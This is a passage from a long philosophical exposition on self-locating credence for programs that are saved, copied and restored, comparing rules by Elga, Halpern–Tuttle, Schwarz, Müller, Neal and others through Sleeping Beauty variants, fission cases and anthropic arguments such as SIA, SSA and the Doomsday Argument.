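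The rule works after memory loss because it uses only the initial credences and the present evidence. It gives a credence of 1/2 for both an agent that has forgotten a coin toss and the traveller in Shangri-La. However, it doesn't determine the initial credences, and it needs a separate principle for the third step. It also has the fault Schwarz describes, since it raises the credence in a faulty copying machine from 1/2 to 2/3 whichever label the program reads.

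Michael Titelbaum's rules allow an agent to lose certainties. They require its credences at two times to agree once it supposes, at each time, whatever it is certain of only at the other. For example, an agent that has forgotten a coin toss is certain of the same relevant facts as before the toss, so its credence in Heads should again be 1/2. The rules can compare credences in a claim only if the agent is certain, at both times, that the claim's truth-value doesn't change between them. A claim containing "I" or "now" may need that word replaced with a term whose reference doesn't change, such as "the instance on A" for "I".

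An instance that has read "A" has such a substitute. It knows nothing about the run that the saved program didn't already know, so its credence in Heads should be 1/2. "I am on A" doesn't change its truth-value between resuming and reading the label, so ordinary conditionalization applies to that interval. For it to give 1/2, the instance must have had equal credence in Heads and in "Tails and I am on A" on resuming. If each credence is h, this leaves 1 − 2h for "Tails and I am on B", which is more than 0, so h is less than 1/2. The rules don't fix h any further. If the credence in Tails is divided equally between A and B, h is 1/3.

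Sarah Moss (2012) treats updating as communication between an earlier and a later self. If a friend on the phone says "I'm cold", you learn that your friend is cold, a claim about the world that both of you can believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this approach assumes that for every self-locating belief there is a claim about the world that the believer is certain has the same truth-value. An agent updates by translating its old beliefs into such claims, revising them in light of the new evidence, and translating the results back into beliefs about "I" and "now".

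After the instance reads "A", it can translate "I" as "the instance on A". Before that, both instances fit the same descriptions if the coin landed Tails, so no ordinary description picks out one of them. Moss also allows claims about a particular thing that don't rely on a description, such as "it rains on that day". But the saved program had no credences about "that instance", so it can't pass on any that would settle how likely the instance is to be on A. Critics of this approach doubt that suitable translations are always available, and copied programs give them good reason to.

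Miriam Schoenfield suggested a smaller change, in which an agent that learns x updates on having learned x. Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem. It seems unlikely to solve it for the copied program, because "I learned that I am on A" is still a claim about one instance, and "some instance learned that it is on A" is true whichever way the coin landed.

### Shifting credences before conditioning

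Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), adds a step before conditionalization. The agent first shifts each centered hypothesis forward to the next point where information arrives, keeping the same credence in it. If the agent is certain that one day has passed, a credence of 0.9 in "it is Sunday" becomes 0.9 in "it is Monday". The agent then conditions on everything it has learned, including evidence about its own position.

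If the agent doesn't know how much time has passed, it divides each credence among the possible intervals in proportion to their probabilities. In Schwarz's example, someone is certain that it is Sunday and then gives probability 0.8 to a gap of 24 hours and 0.2 to one of 48 hours. After the shift, her credence is 0.8 that it is Monday and 0.2 that it is Tuesday. A program that resumes after a pause of unknown length could update in the same way.

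For copying, the 2015 version of the rule needs transition probabilities. The transition probability τ(v, w) is the share of the credence in hypothesis v that should go to its successor w. The shifted credence in w is

Σ P(v) × τ(v, w), summed over every hypothesis v.

In the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty, the saved program assigns a credence of 1/2 each to Heads and Tails. Heads has one successor, on A, which gets the whole 1/2. Tails has two, on A and B, which get 1/4 each if the credence is split evenly. If the instance then reads "A", it rules out B, and its credence in Heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. Lewis defended these figures for Sleeping Beauty.

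Schwarz thinks the original problem has the same structure. If the coin lands Tails and Beauty then loses her memory of Monday, her Sunday credences have two successors, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. A saved program's credences also have two successors if an operator restores the program on two consecutive days.

The even split is an extra assumption. Schwarz finds it plausible for Fred, but allows unequal transition probabilities where one successor continues the original more fully than another, and says there may be no single right choice. The agent also needs its previous credences to apply the rule. Under the rule, an agent that has seen a coin land Heads should remain certain of Heads, which doesn't help once the agent has forgotten the result. The mountain traveller should likewise remain certain inside Shangri-La.

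Meacham published a closely related rule in 2010. Schwarz's blog says the two found the same answer, but their rules differ when copying happens. Under Meacham's rule, every successor inherits its predecessor's full credence, and the credences are then rescaled within each world. Schwarz objects with an example in which you have credence 1/3 in being each of three people in one world. The person on planet X is about to divide in two, while those on planets Y and Z are not. Meacham's rule gives each of the four successors 1/4, so your credence in being on X rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In Schwarz's example, it stays at 1/2 whether you then learn that it is Monday or that it is Tuesday, because one of X's two successors learns the first and the other learns the second. Dividing the original 1/3 between those two successors avoids the increase.

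### What the rules cost

The table gives each rule's credences in the two copying cases. The first two columns of figures are for Heads in the parallel version of Sleeping Beauty, and the last two are for a fault in the machine that may copy the program. The Elga rule stands in for Titelbaum's rules with an equal division.

| Rule | Heads, on resuming | Heads, after reading "A" | Fault, on resuming | Fault, after reading either label |
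|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Tuttle, Meacham (2008) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Schwarz, even split | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All the rules start with a credence of 1/2 in Heads before the copying. Under the Elga rule, this credence changes predictably when the program resumes. Under the Halpern–Tuttle rule, it changes predictably when the instance reads its label, though this is less obvious. On resuming, an instance that follows the Halpern–Tuttle rule with an equal division has credence 3/4 that it will read "A" and keep a credence of 1/2 in Heads, and credence 1/4 that it will read "B" and drop to 0. Its expected credence in Heads after reading the label is therefore 3/8, lower than the 1/2 it has on resuming.

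Schwarz's rule makes no predictable change in either case. He proves more generally that if a claim is certain not to change its truth-value, and the agent knows what it might learn, then at least one possible piece of evidence would not raise the agent's credence in the claim under the rule. This is a strong argument for the rule, but the rule also gives Heads a credence of 2/3 after the agent reads "A". With parallel copies, this seems acceptable, because the coin has already landed and an instance on B would have been evidence for Tails. It is harder to accept for a program restored on successive days if the operator tosses the coin on Monday night, as in the objection to Lewis's view.

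Milano argues that, contrary to the common view, self-locating beliefs don't force us to give up the standard principles. She extends conditionalization to centered hypotheses and argues that, once we represent the Sleeping Beauty problem correctly, its solution satisfies both conditionalization and reflection. She also rejects the principle of indifference that many other solutions use to divide credence among locations within a world.

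### When an agent should trust its later credences

Rachael Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* restricts the reflection principle instead of offering another way to compute credences. It requires an agent to defer to its later credence only if the agent is certain that it will reach that credence by conditionalizing on true evidence. An agent that expects to forget a coin toss, or to enter Shangri-La, doesn't meet this condition, so it may keep its present certainty. A more general version of the principle corrects for the expected distortion. If an agent is certain of Heads now and knows that forgetting will lower its credence to 1/2, it should treat that later credence as 1/2 too low.

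To use the principle, an agent needs to know how it will form its later credences and what could go wrong in the process. For the copied program, the condition fails under the Elga rule, because the drop to 1/3 on resuming doesn't come from conditionalization. The restricted principle therefore doesn't establish whether the drop is right or wrong, and it gives no credence for being on A or B. It helps an agent decide whether to trust a future instance's report, but the instance still needs another rule to produce that report. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* instead generalizes the reflection principle to cover both indexical beliefs and forgetting. Its examples include the prisoner, Sleeping Beauty and Shangri-La.

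Briggs also argues that an agent isn't always incoherent when it accepts bets that guarantee it a loss. This matters for agents that expect to lose information, since someone who remembers what such an agent has forgotten may be able to exploit it even if it reasons well.

Schwarz traces the disagreement over Sleeping Beauty to whether earlier credences should constrain later ones at all. He thinks that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if they should, and that 1/3 follows if credences should depend only on the agent's present evidence. For a human sleeper this is a question about rationality, but for a program it also depends partly on what the operator saves. If the saved state includes reliable credences, the program can shift them and condition on what it learns next. If someone may have altered the saved state, those credences are doubtful evidence, and the program does better to start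 again from initial credences that nobody could have changed.

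## Predicting the next experience of an agent about to be copied

Suppose again that an operator will copy the program from machine A to machine B at noon, then send a 0 to A and a 1 to B. After it resumes, an instance unsure which machine it is on can use any of the rules for dividing or updating credence. Before noon, the program is certain that it is on A and knows what each instance will receive. It is still hard for the program to decide whether to expect a 0 or a 1, because two later instances will remember being this program and they will get different inputs.

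### Location and prediction

An agent asking which instance it is now is choosing among instances that share a local state, but to predict what it will experience next, it has to consider how it is connected to later instances. Before noon there is only one instance, so the program knows which instance it is, but it can't get a probability for its next input from that.

The program could base its prediction on its successors' credences. If both resumed instances will assign a credence of 1/2 to being on A, perhaps the program should now expect a 0 with probability 1/2. This is natural for a single copying, but it requires the extra assumption that an agent should expect to find itself on A with the same probability that its successors will assign to being there. UDASSA does not supply this assumption, because it gives no probabilities for future experiences.

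### Copying one of the copies

In an example from Wei Dai, an operator copies a program from machine A to machine B at noon, then copies the instance on B to machine C at one o'clock. By two o'clock there are three instances. How confident should the program be, before noon, that it will be on A at two?

If the agent halves its expectation at each split, it gets 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. If it counts the final instances, it gets 1/3 for each machine. An auditor would end up at the machines with the first set of probabilities if he followed one instance and tossed a fair coin at each copying to decide which successor to follow. He would get the second set if he waited until two and picked one of the three instances at random. The operator's procedure has no step that corresponds to the coin toss or the random pick.

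At 12:30 there are two instances, one on A and one on B. The instance on A will still be there at two o'clock, and the instance on B will have no successor on A. The program should therefore assign the same probability to being on A at both times. Counting instances conflicts with this, because it gives 1/2 at 12:30 and 1/3 at two. No transition probabilities can produce both figures, since all the probability assigned to A at 12:30 must stay on A.

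| Rule | A at 12:30 | A at 2:00 | B at 2:00 | C at 2:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve at each split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Count the instances at each time | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Count only the final instances | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Halving is consistent over time, but it makes the result depend on the order of copying. If the operator makes both copies from A at noon in a single three-way split, each machine gets a probability of 1/3. If he copies A to B and then B to C while all the instances are still paused, A gets 1/2. The three instances are the same in both cases, and their memories don't record which procedure he used. Anyone who prefers halving has to explain why the source of the third copy should matter.

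Counting only the final instances is also consistent, but it makes the program's expectations for 12:30 depend on later events. If the operator calls off the second copying, the figure for A at 12:30 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If he instead doubles the instances descended from B ten times, producing 1,024, the figure for A falls to 1/1,025. The rule also requires a final time, and there is none for an agent that may be copied indefinitely.

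### The anthropic trilemma

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the forum LessWrong, turned this kind of conflict into what he called the anthropic trilemma. In his thought experiment, you are a program with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You arrange to be suspended during the draw. If the ticket wins, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, runs them for ten seconds so that they all see the win, and merges them back into one. If it loses, your computer simply wakes you.

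Counting gives the win a weight of 10^12 × 10^−9, or 1,000, against about 1 for the loss, so you should be about 99.9% sure that you will wake up and see a win. After the merger, there is only one instance whether you won or lost, so the chance of having won returns to one in a billion. Yudkowsky specified a quantum lottery so that, on the many-worlds view, the ticket wins in some branch. The Elga rule gives the same figures for an ordinary draw.

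He considered these ways out:

1. Accept that the win will last. You could then steer your own future experience by briefly running more copies, although nobody else would see you win any more often.
2. Accept that expectations about one's own future don't combine like probabilities. You would expect to see a win in five seconds, expect any win you see to last, and still expect to have lost in fifteen seconds.
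3. Give up the idea of a personal future. No later person would then be a continuation of you in a sense that lets you anticipate that person's experiences instead of a stranger's.
4. Deny that a trillion identical copies carry more weight than one.

Yudkowsky called the problem a trilemma because he doubted that the last of these helps. Each copy could see a slightly different detail and forget it before the merger, so there would be a trillion different people for ten seconds.

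The second option amounts to counting the instances at each time, which leads to the inconsistency shown in the table. Halving avoids this because the copies made after a win share its one-in-a-billion probability, and merging them adds the shares back together, so the chance of a win stays the same throughout. This is a good reason to prefer halving for prediction, though halving still makes the result depend on how the operator makes the copies.

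### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about before the split

Yudkowsky's third exit touches on an older dispute about fission, the division of one person into two. Jones and Müller (2026) review this dispute in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, using an example in which a machine duplicates a person named Freya. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Both are physically and psychologically continuous with the original. But if both are the same person as the original, they are the same person as each other, which is hard to believe because they go on to lead separate lives.

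Derek Parfit concluded that "Which of them will I be?" has no answer. In one of his examples, a scanner on Earth builds a replica of a traveller on Mars but damages the traveller's heart, so that he will soon die. Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, that the traveller has this continuity with his replica, and that there is no further fact about whether the replica is him. On this account, the program in the two-machine case isn't missing any fact before noon. Jones and Müller add that a follower of Parfit could still think it rational to form expectations. Parfit held that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and people who expect to survive in the ordinary way try to predict what they will see.

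On Parfit's account, there is a definite answer to whether a replica is you if only one exists, but not if there are two. Jones and Müller report Bishop's objection that the existence of somebody else shouldn't affect whether a given person is you.

Theodore Sider holds that a person is a momentary stage, and that "I will wake in the blue room" means that a suitably related later stage wakes there. Freya can then truly say that she will wake in the blue room and that she will wake in the green room, but not that she will wake in both at once. If the program uses "I will" this way, it can be certain that it will get a 0 and also certain that it will get a 1. These certainties add up to 2, so they can't be probabilities for a single next input.

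David Lewis, by contrast, allowed for uncertainty before the split. He took a person to be a whole history, which Jones and Müller describe as a four-dimensional worm. On his view, two people who will separate share their early stages, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. So before the split, Freya can wonder which of the two people she is.

In Dai's case, Lewis's view implies that three people share machine A before noon. If the program divides its credence equally among them, it assigns 1/3 to A at every time, as in the last row of the table. As in that row, the answer depends on later copying, because what the operator does at one o'clock determines how many people share the machine before noon. Another difficulty is that the three people share one thought when the program thinks "I will stay on A". That thought would have to be true of one of them and false of the other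 two, and it is unclear what makes "I" refer to any one of them.

### Uncertainty that starts after the split

On another view, the agent has nothing to be uncertain about before the copying but becomes genuinely uncertain afterward. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, defend this view for the Everett (many-worlds) interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each branch has its own version of the observer. An observer who knows the state of the universe and its laws can predict every branch. Once the branches have separated, she is uncertain which one she is in until she looks at the result. Similarly, the copied program is uncertain from when it resumes until it reads the machine's label.

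One of their examples branches in the same way as repeated copying. Alice's device measures a particle as "up" or "down". If the result is "up", Bob's device measures a second particle, which also has two possible results, so there are three branches in all. Counting the branches equally would give each a probability of 1/3. But quantum mechanics assigns each branch a number called an amplitude, and under the standard rule a branch's probability is the square of its amplitude. This gives 1/2 for "down" and 1/4 for each of the two "up" branches, the same as halving the probability at each split.

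Sebens and Carroll argue that the squared amplitudes are the only rational credences. Their main premise is that changes to the environment alone shouldn't affect an observer's credences about the result of a measurement on her own system. Suppose Alice looks at her device only after Bob's has finished. Under branch counting, her credence in "down" would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when Bob's device measured its particle, although nothing had happened to her own. Using the squared amplitudes keeps her credence at 1/2.

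This argument doesn't support halving for programs, because ordinary copies have no amplitudes. Sebens and Carroll recommend equal credence in each classical copy, so by their rule an instance that hasn't read its label at two o'clock should give each machine 1/3. That settles what the instance should believe about its location after the copying, but not what the program should expect before noon. Sebens and Carroll think an agent can have rules for rational decisions before a measurement even if it has nothing to be uncertain about.

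In *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, Gao (2026) doubts that self-locating uncertainty exists even after a quantum split. He argues that an observer is in a particular branch only if her physical state contains a record of the result, and that she is uncertain only if she doesn't know the result. To meet both conditions, she would need a memory part that holds the record and a decision part that has no access to it. The memory part has no beliefs, so it can't be uncertain. The decision part is in the same state in every branch, so on Gao's account there is no fact about which branch it is in. The two parts are a single agent only if they exchange information, which would end the uncertainty.

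Gao applies this to Lev Vaidman's example of an observer who takes a sleeping pill and wakes without access to the result. He replies that only her decision part is ignorant, and that this part does not belong to a particular branch, so it cannot be ignorant of which branch it is in.

He limits the argument to quantum branching and grants that people would be genuinely uncertain after ordinary fission, because their physical states needn't contain information about which successor they are. The instances on A and B would then be uncertain too. But one of his replies makes this limit hard to keep. He considers the objection that an observer's surroundings could place her in a branch, and answers that the observer and her surroundings together contain the result, so together they aren't uncertain. By the same reasoning, the program and its machine together contain the machine's serial number,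 so together they wouldn't be uncertain about where the program was running.

It seems better to say that an agent is uncertain whenever its own local state lacks the information, even if a nearby disk stores it. Gao also rejects Sleeping Beauty as a precedent, arguing that Monday and Tuesday belong to different possible worlds. This is a mistake, because after Tails both wakings occur in the same world.

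### Why the next observation is not an ordinary random variable

Jones and Müller trace the problem to the mathematics of prediction. In their first thought experiment, two copies of Freya each see the colour of their room, fall asleep and forget it. The experimenter then merges them into one Freya. Before the experiment, Freya may want to assign a probability to seeing green. Probability theory would normally represent what she sees by a random variable with one value in each possible history. But this history contains two observations, so there are two variables, one for each copy. Classical physics has no variable for "the colour that Freya sees".

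The same is true of the program that will get a 0 on A and a 1 on B. There is only one run, and a random variable on runs would have to assign "my next input" a single value in that run. After the copying, the modeller can define such a variable on centered hypotheses, because each one marks a single instance. Before noon, the only instance to mark is the one about to be copied, so centering doesn't select between the two inputs.

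Jones and Müller conclude that any figure from 0 to 1 for Freya's private chance of seeing green is consistent with everything an outsider could measure. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the figure, because an experimenter who goes through the machine many times becomes many experimenters with different records, and someone has to decide whose records count. They limit their claim to classical physics as it stands and don't rule out a later theory supplying the missing variable.

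Jones and Müller prove that adding equal division to the physics as a rule for Freya's expectations conflicts with two plausible assumptions. In their second thought experiment, a machine copies Freya and her friend Wigner into N laboratories. Someone tosses a fair coin in each laboratory, and if it lands Heads, the machine duplicates that laboratory's Freya but not its Wigner. If N is large, about N Freyas wake after Heads and N/2 after Tails, so equal division gives Freya a credence of 1/3 in Tails, while Wigner's is 1/2.

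The first assumption is that Freya's prediction shouldn't change if she learns the number of her laboratory before the toss. Once she knows it, she faces a single coin toss, so she should give Tails a probability of 1/3 even if there is only one laboratory. In general, if outcome i has probability pᵢ and leads to mᵢ copies, she should expect it with probability proportional to mᵢ × pᵢ. This is the Elga rule applied to the future, and it yields the 99.9% in Yudkowsky's lottery.

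The other assumption is that you can be almost sure of something if you are certain that someone with the same theory and the same knowledge of the world is almost sure of it. Suppose the machine makes 100 Freyas after Heads and only one after Tails. Freya gives Tails a credence of 1/101, so she is almost sure of Heads. Wigner can work this out, but his own credence in Heads is still 1/2, even though there is only one laboratory and they are both reasoning about the same coin.

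A supporter of counting can reject the assumption about agreement. As Jones and Müller point out, the paradox weakens if Freya and Wigner each ask "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows Heads?", because Freya's answer can differ from Wigner's. But the proof also extends Elga's principle from instances in the same world to what a single Freya should expect before a toss that may duplicate her. Someone who halves at each split can accept the principle for instances that already exist and still reject this extension. Freya then expects Tails with probability 1/2, as Wigner does.

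### Müller's algorithmic idealism

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, tries to supply the missing prediction directly. He starts with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it as a simulation. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the computer. His doctor replies that this isn't a real question, since the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world. Müller thinks the question needs an answer, which people may one day have to act on.

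Müller's theory has two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment depends on its self state, an abstract pattern that could be written as a string of bits. For the copied program, this would roughly be the contents of its memory. The second is that the agent will be in another self state next, and the probability of each candidate depends only on the present one. A universal method of induction, which predicts by extending regularities in past data, gives these probabilities. Müller treats them as a law of nature that determines what will happen to the agent, whatever the agent believes.

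In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state x is a string that grows by one bit at a time. Let M(x) be a variant of the universal prior, the probability that a random program's output begins with x. The probability that the string y comes next is

M(y|x) = M(xy) / M(x).

For example, after n ones in a row, the probability that the next bit is a zero is roughly 1/n for most n. If a computable process generates the bits, these predictions almost surely approach the true probabilities as the string grows. Müller uses this theorem to argue that the theory agrees with physics in ordinary situations.

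When an agent is copied, Müller's theory differs from all the counting rules. It identifies the agent with the self state, which both machines carry, so Müller rejects the idea that the agent is one of the copies and just doesn't know which one. In his theory, "What will I experience next?" always has an answer, but "Am I on A or on B?" has none until some input makes the two memories differ.

Suppose the program's memory records a long series of zeros. M then gives a higher probability to another 0, which is the input on A, than to a 1, however many other instances get a 1. If each instance instead gets a long, irregular serial number unrelated to anything in memory, Jones and Müller note that M gives these strings about the same probability, so the instances are again about equally probable. If the instances in Dai's case get their numbers only at two o'clock, this suggests about 1/3 for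 each machine. If the instances on A and B already get numbers at 12:30, and those on B and C get further ones at two, the probabilities multiply to about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The order of copying then matters only if it affects what the instances observe.

Müller uses the same reasoning for Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance in a very large universe, with false memories. He argues that even if they vastly outnumber ordinary brains with your memories, you should expect life on Earth to continue as usual, because that best extends the regularities in your memory. The two kinds of brain will have different experiences later, so at most one can develop as his theory would predict from your self state. That is the ordinary brain, and Müller calls the Boltzmann brain a "probabilistic changeling". An outside observer would probably see the Boltzmann brain disintegrate or meet high-temperature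 radiation, but under his theory you should not expect this to happen to you.

The number of copies may still affect the prediction in some cases. M(y|x) adds up the contributions of all programs that print x followed by y, and some of these may compute a world and track one copy in it. If equally short addresses can locate extra copies, those copies add more such programs. Müller cites a detailed calculation for Boltzmann brains in the bit model, but a similar result for simulated people is only his expectation.

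The theory also doesn't give an exact probability for a single copying event. Like the universal prior, M depends on the choice of universal machine, and Müller counts as predictions only the results that hold for every choice. This works well when a long record leads to the same result for every machine. But the probability of one new bit that separates A from B may vary with the machine, in which case the theory gives no definite answer.

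Agreement with physics doesn't favor this theory over its rivals, since halving and counting also give the usual probabilities when nobody makes copies. The theories differ only in cases that no outsider can check. Müller accepts this and says that such predictions can only be tested privately. But each successor of a copied program will get a result that seems to confirm or refute the prediction, and different successors may reach opposite conclusions.

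Müller also answers the charge that a theory built on one agent's self state is solipsistic. In his view, all self states exist as mathematical structures, and two agents share a world when each one's own probabilities match what the other observes. He proves that this happens in the bit model as an agent's record grows. The theory would still greatly change how we think about simulations. For example, shutting down a closed simulation would leave its inhabitants' experiences almost unaffected, because their self states would still have likely successors.

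Müller regards the bit model as preliminary, partly because its strings can only grow. An agent in it never forgets anything, so the model can't describe Freya's merger or a program that an operator restores to an earlier state.

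## Whether experience can show how many copies exist

A program that resumes from a saved state may not know how many other instances are running. Sometimes it can find out by reading a log, getting a message from another instance or seeing its own instance number. It is much less clear whether the program can learn anything about the number of instances just from the fact that it is running, or from an experience unrelated to copying.

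Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin and resumes one instance if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails. The instances all have the same memory and know the plan. Each later sees a number showing its place in the order the operator resumed them.

### Existing, and reading an instance number

The table gives the odds of Tails to Heads under each rule.

| What the instance knows | Elga rule, SIA | Halpern–Tuttle rule | SSA, with all the instances as the reference class |
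|---|---|---|---|
| It is running | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Its number is 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Its number is 417 | certain of Tails | certain of Tails | certain of Tails |

The last row describes ordinary evidence, because no instance gets the number 417 after Heads. In the first row, as in Sleeping Beauty, the Elga rule counts instances, the Halpern–Tuttle rule does not, and the result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class also includes 1,000 other observers who exist whichever way the coin lands, the instances make up half of it after Tails and 1/1,001 of it after Heads, so the odds become about 500 to 1 in favor of Tails. Adlam thinks her view of self-location leads to the double halfers' answer, which would keep the odds at 1 to 1 in the first two rows.

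The second row has the same structure as the Doomsday Argument, which Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, takes from John Leslie, who credits Brandon Carter. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and you think it equally likely that there will be 10^11 or 10^14 humans in total. If you reason as if you were a randomly chosen human, your credence in the larger number falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000. Neal considers this absurd, because the result depends on whether we count extinct species, apes, or descendants with computers in their brains. Under the Elga rule, reading "1" only cancels the earlier shift towards Tails, so there is no Doomsday effect.

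### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher illustrates an unwelcome consequence of the Elga rule and SIA. In Neal's version, one theory of the universe predicts about ten trillion intelligent species, another predicts about ten, and both fit the ordinary evidence equally well. The rules lead the philosopher to think the first theory is a trillion times as likely. Almost no experiment could then change his mind, because the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck is far greater than one in a trillion. Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, adds that this kind of reasoning, with some plausible extensions, leads to certainty that the universe is infinite.

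A copied program can be presumptuous in the same way. Suppose the operator sends every instance the same report of how many he resumed, the report is wrong 1% of the time, and the number it gives is one. Under the Elga rule, the odds of Tails were 1,000 to 1 before the report, and the report divides them by 99. The program therefore still assigns odds of about 10 to 1 to being one of 1,000 instances.

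Defenders of SIA point out that it favours theories only for having more observers who could be you. Hartle and Srednicki had described a theory on which Jupiter has far more inhabitants than Earth. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reply that SIA raises the odds of this theory, but finding oneself human then lowers them by the same factor, to their original value. Neal considers a theory that bacteria are intelligent. Bacteria outnumber humans by about 10^21 to one, but that does not make the theory more likely, since you know you are not a bacterium. Similarly, a program that knows which model it is gets no evidence from its own existence that the operator is running many copies of a different model.

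Another defence uses an outside observer. Suppose that after Heads the operator runs a single instance on one of his 1,000 machines, chosen at random, and after Tails he runs one on every machine. An auditor who doesn't know how the coin landed decides in advance to phone machine 417, and an instance answers. An answer had a probability of 1/1,000 after Heads and 1 after Tails, so the auditor's odds of Tails are 1,000 to 1. The instance has the same information as the auditor, so it would be strange for them to disagree. Barlow makes this kind of agreement a principle and proves that, in cases like this one, only the Elga rule's credences satisfy it while also dividing credence equally among the occupied machines.

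If the instance uses SSA with only instances in its reference class, its odds are still 1 to 1 after the call. Neal shows that two observers who use SSA can agree if their reference class includes them both. Here both would arrive at about 2 to 1. But the auditor would have to start with odds of 500 to 1 in favor of Heads merely because he is not an instance, and the figures would change if a colleague joined him. An instance that uses the Halpern–Tuttle rule has the same odds as the auditor after it gets a call. But an instance that gets no call stays at about 1 to 1, so a call can raise an instance's credence in Tails, while the lack of one hardly lowers it.

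Neal makes the same case for SIA in astronomy. Marochnik's theory is that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow band of the galaxy. Suppose the band contains a twentieth of the stars, and that we initially consider this theory as likely as one on which such planets form everywhere. SIA makes the odds 20 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, and they return to even when we discover that the Sun is in the band. With SSA alone, the odds start even and the discovery makes them 20 to 1 in favour of the theory. Neal finds the first pattern more reasonable. Similarly, if we find a fish in a lake we already knew to be acidic, we learn nothing about whether that kind of fish also lives in other lakes.

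Neal concedes that the viewpoint of an outside observer does not support the self-indication assumption (SIA) when theories differ in the size of the universe rather than in how densely observers fill it. For those cases, Ken Olum suggested lowering a theory's prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts, which cancels the extra weight SIA gives to larger universes. Neal finds this contrived, but he thinks we have no sound basis for any prior about matters such as the overall shape of space. He also notes that a supporter of the smaller universe could offset the larger one's advantage by positing a trillion more universes like the smaller one.

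These replies don't help the program, because the fair coin already fixes its prior. An instance that follows the Elga rule must accept odds of 1,000 to 1. The auditor's phone call makes this easier to accept, since he reaches the same odds by ordinary reasoning. The choice of rule may also matter less in cosmology than it seems, since Barlow finds that the Elga rule and its main rival differ little when a system has many observers and many independent parts, as multiverse models typically do.

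### Private evidence when there are many instances

The Halpern–Tuttle rule avoids presumption about the number of instances, but it can make an instance's own measurements uninformative. Suppose there are certainly 1,000 instances, each with its own thermometer that is wrong 1% of the time. The weather is equally likely to be hot or cold, and an instance's thermometer reads "hot".

In this example, 1,000 instances each see a separate thermometer that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, and hot and cold weather are equally likely beforehand. About 990 instances see "hot" if it is hot and about 10 do if it is cold, so an instance that sees "hot" should put the odds of hot weather at 99 to 1 under the Elga rule. SSA gives the same odds. The Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves them at about 1 to 1, because at least one instance will almost certainly see "hot" in either weather. Even when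 it is cold, the chance of this is over 99.99%. If there were only one instance, the same reading would justify odds of 99 to 1.

Bostrom raised this problem for cosmology, calling it the problem of freak observers. In a large enough universe, someone makes each possible mistaken observation, so knowing that someone made a given observation tells us almost nothing. He used this problem to argue for SSA. The problem also seems a serious objection to using the Halpern–Tuttle rule for programs that run in parallel.

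### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal tries to solve the problem without SSA or SIA. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability, under that hypothesis, that someone exists with exactly your memories, and then rescale. "Non-indexical" means the evidence contains no "I" or "now". When applied to the same local state, Neal's rule gives the same credences about runs as the Halpern–Tuttle rule, but Neal insists on including every detail, even those that seem irrelevant.

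For people, the details of an experience make a large difference. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fly on the wall may crawl upwards on Monday and downwards on Tuesday. Beauty wakes twice after Tails and once after Heads, which gives her exact experience two chances to occur instead of one, so her credence in Heads is about 1/3.

Neal works through a similar case without memory loss. An experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely, and each subject tosses a coin three times. You record Heads, Tails, Tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, your credence that there are 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. Neal calls this invalid because it leaves out other things you know about that subject, who also had your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding. If you include these, your credence rises to 20/210,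 or about 0.095. Each possible number of subjects then has a credence proportional to that number, as it would under SIA.

A restored program may have no such details. Suppose the 1 or 1,000 instances have identical memories, and each then sees its own random 10-bit label. There are 1,024 possible labels. After Heads, the probability that some instance sees a particular label, such as 0110100111, is 1/1,024. After Tails, it is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, or about 0.62. The odds of Tails are therefore

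(1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000) × 1,024, or about 640 to 1.

The result depends on the length of the label.

| Bits in the label | Odds of Tails to Heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | about 640 to 1 |
| 15 | about 985 to 1 |
| 20 | about 999.5 to 1 |

With short labels, some instance is almost certain to see any given label after Tails, so further copies add almost nothing to that probability. Two instances are unlikely to see the same label when labels are long, so each copy raises the probability by about the same amount. The odds of Tails then approach 1,000 to 1, as under the Elga rule.

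Human memories are far into the second range. Neal estimates that if each of a person's 10^11 neurons stored only one bit, there would be 2^(10^11) possible sets of memories, and that the observable universe contains at most 10^42 observers. He therefore limits his argument to universes too small to contain an exact duplicate of you, a condition that copied programs can easily violate.

Long labels also make the thermometer useful again. With a 10-bit label, an instance that reads "hot" gets odds of about 64 to 1, and with longer labels the odds approach 99 to 1.

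### Whether the effect of irrelevant detail is a fault

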